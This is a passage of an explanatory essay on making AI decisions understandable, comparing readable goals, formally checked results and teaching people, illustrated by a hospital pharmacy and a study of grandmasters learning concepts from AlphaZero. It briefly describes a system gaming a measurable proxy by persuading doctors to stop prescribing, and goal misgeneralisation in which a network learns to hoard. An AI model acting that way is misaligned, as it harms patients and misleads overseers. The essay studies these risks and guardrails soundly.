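Some people would accept an opaque world model if they could read the system's goals. They argue that a system that knows more than humans do will inevitably know some things humans don't understand, but that a description of what it should aim for may be quite short. In the simplest version, an opaque network predicts the consequences of each plan, a readable formula scores those consequences, and ordinary code picks the plan with the best score.

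The hospital could add the price of each order to a penalty of £5,000 for every day a patient goes without the antibiotic. Suppose the usual order costs £2,000 and has a 34% chance of leading to ten missed days. Its expected cost is £2,000 + 0.34 × 10 × £5,000 = £19,000. If the larger order costs £7,200 and reduces the chance to 2%, its expected cost is £8,200, so the system chooses it. With a penalty of £500, the totals would be £3,700 and £7,300, so the system would keep the usual order.

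The pharmacist can now see that the decision depends on how much the hospital would pay to avoid a missed day, and she can argue with the managers about that figure. But she can't tell why the network predicts a 34% chance of missed days, which is what she most needs to know if she suspects a mistake.

Game-playing programs show that an explicit goal can work well with opaque predictions. AlphaZero's designers could state its goal exactly, because the rules of chess define a win. A hospital's goals are harder to define. If nobody can find where the network represents the concept "a patient who needs this drug", the formula for the goal has to use something measurable, such as the number of prescriptions the pharmacy could not fill. A system that persuaded doctors to stop prescribing the drug would get an excellent score. Readable goals at least make this kind of error easier to find. Researchers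 found one in the health software that used cost as a measure of need.

Ruthenis's proposal is partly a response to this problem. If people could find the right concept in the world model, they could define the goal in terms of patients instead of prescriptions. They could also discard the system's old plans and values and train a new decision-maker on the same knowledge. So designers who want readable goals may need to read at least part of the world model too.

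Developers also have to make sure that the written goal is the one that controls the system. If they use the formula only to reward a network during training, the network may learn a different goal that earns the same rewards, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. For example, a network trained only in years of plentiful supply might learn to keep the shelves full, and continue hoarding when other hospitals run short. The formula would still be readable, but it would not describe the goal the network had learned.

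This design can keep the accuracy of the best available predictor. Its explanations are even less complete than Scientist AI's, because they cover the system's goals but not its predictions.

### Checking the result

People can sometimes verify an answer without knowing how anyone found it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Mathematicians can make proofs checkable in this way by writing them in a formal language. A program then accepts each line only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B".

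The theorem that four colours are enough for any map, which Kempe had failed to prove, is a well-known case. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through far too many cases for people to check by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that software could verify. Anyone who accepts this proof has to trust the checking program and be sure that the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it. They don't have to trust or understand whoever wrote the proof, so an opaque network could have written it.

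The pharmacist can verify part of the hospital's plan in this way. Suppose the hospital needs 1,500 packs. One supplier charges £4 a pack but has only 900, and another charges £6 and has plenty. The system proposes to buy 900 from the first and 600 from the second, for £7,200, and it can prove that no plan is cheaper. At £6 each, the packs would cost £9,000. Each pack from the cheaper supplier saves £2, and there are only 900 of them, so the hospital can save at most £1,800. The pharmacist can check this in a minute, even if the system compared a million plans.

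Whether the hospital needs 1,500 packs depends on a forecast that nobody can verify until the month is over, so the proof doesn't establish it. Similarly, software can confirm that an order fits in the storeroom and that no drug will expire before its planned use, but only if the figures for space and use are right. Checking therefore works best where people can state exactly what they want and the facts are not in dispute.

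For vaguer requirements, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another system's action will do harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. They want it to be stricter when the estimate is uncertain. If the hospital's limit is 1%, the guardrail might block an order with an estimated risk of 0.6% because the true figure could be as high as 1.5%. It could also block an action that is dangerous under only one plausible reading of the safety rules. This is a sensible precaution, but the guardrail's estimate is a network's prediction, and nobody can check it the way they can check a proof.

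Checking lets people be certain of whatever the checker covers without having to follow the system's reasoning. Durán would trust an algorithm partly because of its record. A proof checker makes that record irrelevant, so the pharmacist could safely accept a verified saving from a system that had been wrong every month for a year.

### Teaching people what the system knows

The remaining design leaves the system unchanged and tries to improve its users. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this on four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

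They first looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network. For a given position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger along the preferred line and involved as few of the network's units as possible. Such a pattern might represent an idea behind the choice, but players might already know that idea, or it might apply to only one position.

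To test whether a concept was useful, the researchers tried to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. This stage, including the search for a suitable student, eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

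Each grandmaster then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. One player improved from 0 out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth improved from 6 out of 16 to 7. (The published table gives his second score as 7 out of 15, but the gain it reports fits 16.) Together, they improved from 13 out of 52 to 24. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

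In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seemed to waste a move, but the advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing.

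The results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues describe them only as a proof of concept. With so few puzzles per concept, easier puzzles in the second test could explain some of the improvement. The solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who learned from unrelated AlphaZero games, which would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts.

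The players also received no description of any concept. Schut and colleagues tried to put some of the concepts into words, but warned that their explanations might not capture them fully. If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them from examples, as Polanyi's pupils learn a skill. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is part of what comprehensibility requires, but some of their new knowledge was probably tacit, which may have made their own thinking slightly more opaque.

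The head pharmacist could study past months in which the system ordered far more than she would have, and what happened next. She might learn to recognise the early signs of a shortage. But this would be harder than learning chess, where a player can study a position for hours and compare her move with a far stronger player's. The pharmacist would see only a few shortages a year and might never know whether a large order had been necessary.

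A hospital could also divide the work of understanding the system, as airliner engineers do. A buyer could learn how it evaluates suppliers, a microbiologist how it predicts infections, and an engineer how its parts combine. This requires parts with few connections between them, which even sparse networks don't always have. The main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but those of the circuit for brackets have 283. The specialists might also miss problems caused by the parts interacting. If the microbiologist approves a switch to another antibiotic in the same week that the buyer approves a smaller order for it, the hospital may run out even if each decision is reasonable on its own.

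Teaching relaxes the demand for comprehensibility without requiring a less accurate system. Only some trained people need to understand the system, each perhaps only in part. Patients would still have to trust the specialists.

The table compares the designs. The hospital could combine several of them. For example, the pharmacist could read the goals and statements about suppliers while software checks the prices.

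| Design | Accuracy | Completeness | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse networks | Relaxed: the same ability takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing | Nearly full for a few small circuits, unproven for whole models | High for engineers on simple tasks |
| Readable world model | Untested at the scale of leading models | Relaxed: covers the theories but not all the inference | High if statements keep their intended meaning |
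| Readable goals | Can match the best opaque predictor | Relaxed further: covers the aims but not the predictions | High for the goals, low for the forecasts |
| Checked results | Certain for the properties checked, unknown for the rest | Covers only what people can specify exactly | Relaxed: people understand the check but not the reasoning |
| Teaching people | Unchanged | Limited so far to a few concepts in chess | Relaxed: only trained people understand, and partly without words |
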